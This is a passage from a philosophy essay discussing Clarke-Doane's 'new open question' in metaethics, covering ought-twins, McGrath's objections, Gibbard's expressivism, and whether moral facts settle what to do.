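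Perhaps there are no ought-twins, because the world contains few genuine properties. But Clarke-Doane finds it awkward to hold that properties are scarce yet include moral ones. The man could also still ask whether to go by moral facts. Clarke-Doane quotes Blackburn's remark that "for any fact, there is a question of what to do about it".

The remaining reply is that there is no further question, because knowing that you ought to do something *is* settling on it. Clarke-Doane argues that if "settling" is a factual relation between knowledge and action, there is also settling-twin, and the same problem arises again. If instead saying that knowledge settles the matter expresses a commitment, the problem does stop, but a commitment stops it rather than another fact.

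In "Starry, Starry 'Right'" (*Analysis*, 2025), Sarah McGrath criticises the argument by pointing out that some facts do seem to settle a question of this practical kind, since facts about what will happen settle what to expect. If you know that it will rain tomorrow, you have nothing left to decide about whether to expect it. Clarke-Doane replies in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath* (2024) that "it will rain" no more entails "you ought to expect rain" than any other "is" entails an "ought". He compares the case to that of someone who accepts the premises of an argument but doubts the rule that leads to the conclusion, and who can ask whether to infer according to our logic or a rival one.

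McGrath's example may be a stronger objection than this reply allows. If knowing that it will rain doesn't settle whether to expect rain, then no fact meets the standard for settling, and moral facts are not especially defective for failing it. Clarke-Doane accepts that no facts settle what to do, and says that settling it is "an act, an expression of agency". But realists such as Enoch, who think that normative facts are for deliberating with, could then say that moral facts settle what to do in the sense that tomorrow's weather settles what to expect. Whether that is enough depends on whether the ought-twin is as easy to dismiss as a policy of expecting what won't happen.

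McGrath also suggests that "ought" may have no rivals, just as some philosophers of mind deny that unconscious things could have a property very like consciousness. Clarke-Doane answers that the argument does not depend on rivals. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that the child will die without help and that she can help. She does not also need to know that helping would be good, and if she stops to check, she has, in Bernard Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". The neighbour who sees the man with the lighter fluid is in the same position. So it makes sense to ask whether to consult moral facts at all, even if they have no rivals.

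McGrath is willing to accept this picture of deliberation. Perhaps people decide based on the underlying reasons, such as the kitten's pain, and moral theories then explain why certain actions are the ones to do. She compares this to the work of linguists, who write down the rules of grammar without telling anyone how to talk. Clarke-Doane objects that this would make ethics only as practical as psychology or economics. But many people who believe W would not mind if the man's reason to stop is the pain rather than the wrongness. Hayward made a similar point in objecting to non-naturalism on moral grounds.

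Clarke-Doane thinks that only philosophers like Gibbard, who identify the question of what one ought to do with the question of what to do, avoid the new open question. Deciding ends in an intention, and a person can do only one thing at a time, so there is no twin decision to make. This is an advantage for expressivism, although expressivists must still solve the Frege-Geach problem. The advantage is also clearer for "ought" than for "wrong". On Gibbard's account, to think that burning the kitten is wrong is to plan to feel guilt and resentment over it, and a guilt-tinged aversion to doing it. He leaves open whether someone who plans to feel such an aversion must also plan, all things considered, not to do the act. So the man could perhaps think W, in Gibbard's sense, and still have to decide whether to strike the match.

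The new open question adds a second gap to the one between P and W. Clarke-Doane goes a step beyond Hume: "One cannot even derive what to do from what we ought to do!" This gap doesn't depend on physics, since it would remain even if P included God's commands or a list of non-natural facts. Adding a chapter on ethics to Wittgenstein's book would not close it either. So if someone reads P and feels that it contains no instruction for the man to stop, part of what she feels is missing may be something no description could supply.

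The gap between P and W is a separate matter, because W is a sentence and the man's decision is not. A naturalist can hold that W follows from P, with or without Q, and agree that the man still has to decide what to do about it. But non-naturalists can't reject naturalism on the grounds that natural facts leave open what to do if non-natural facts leave it open too.
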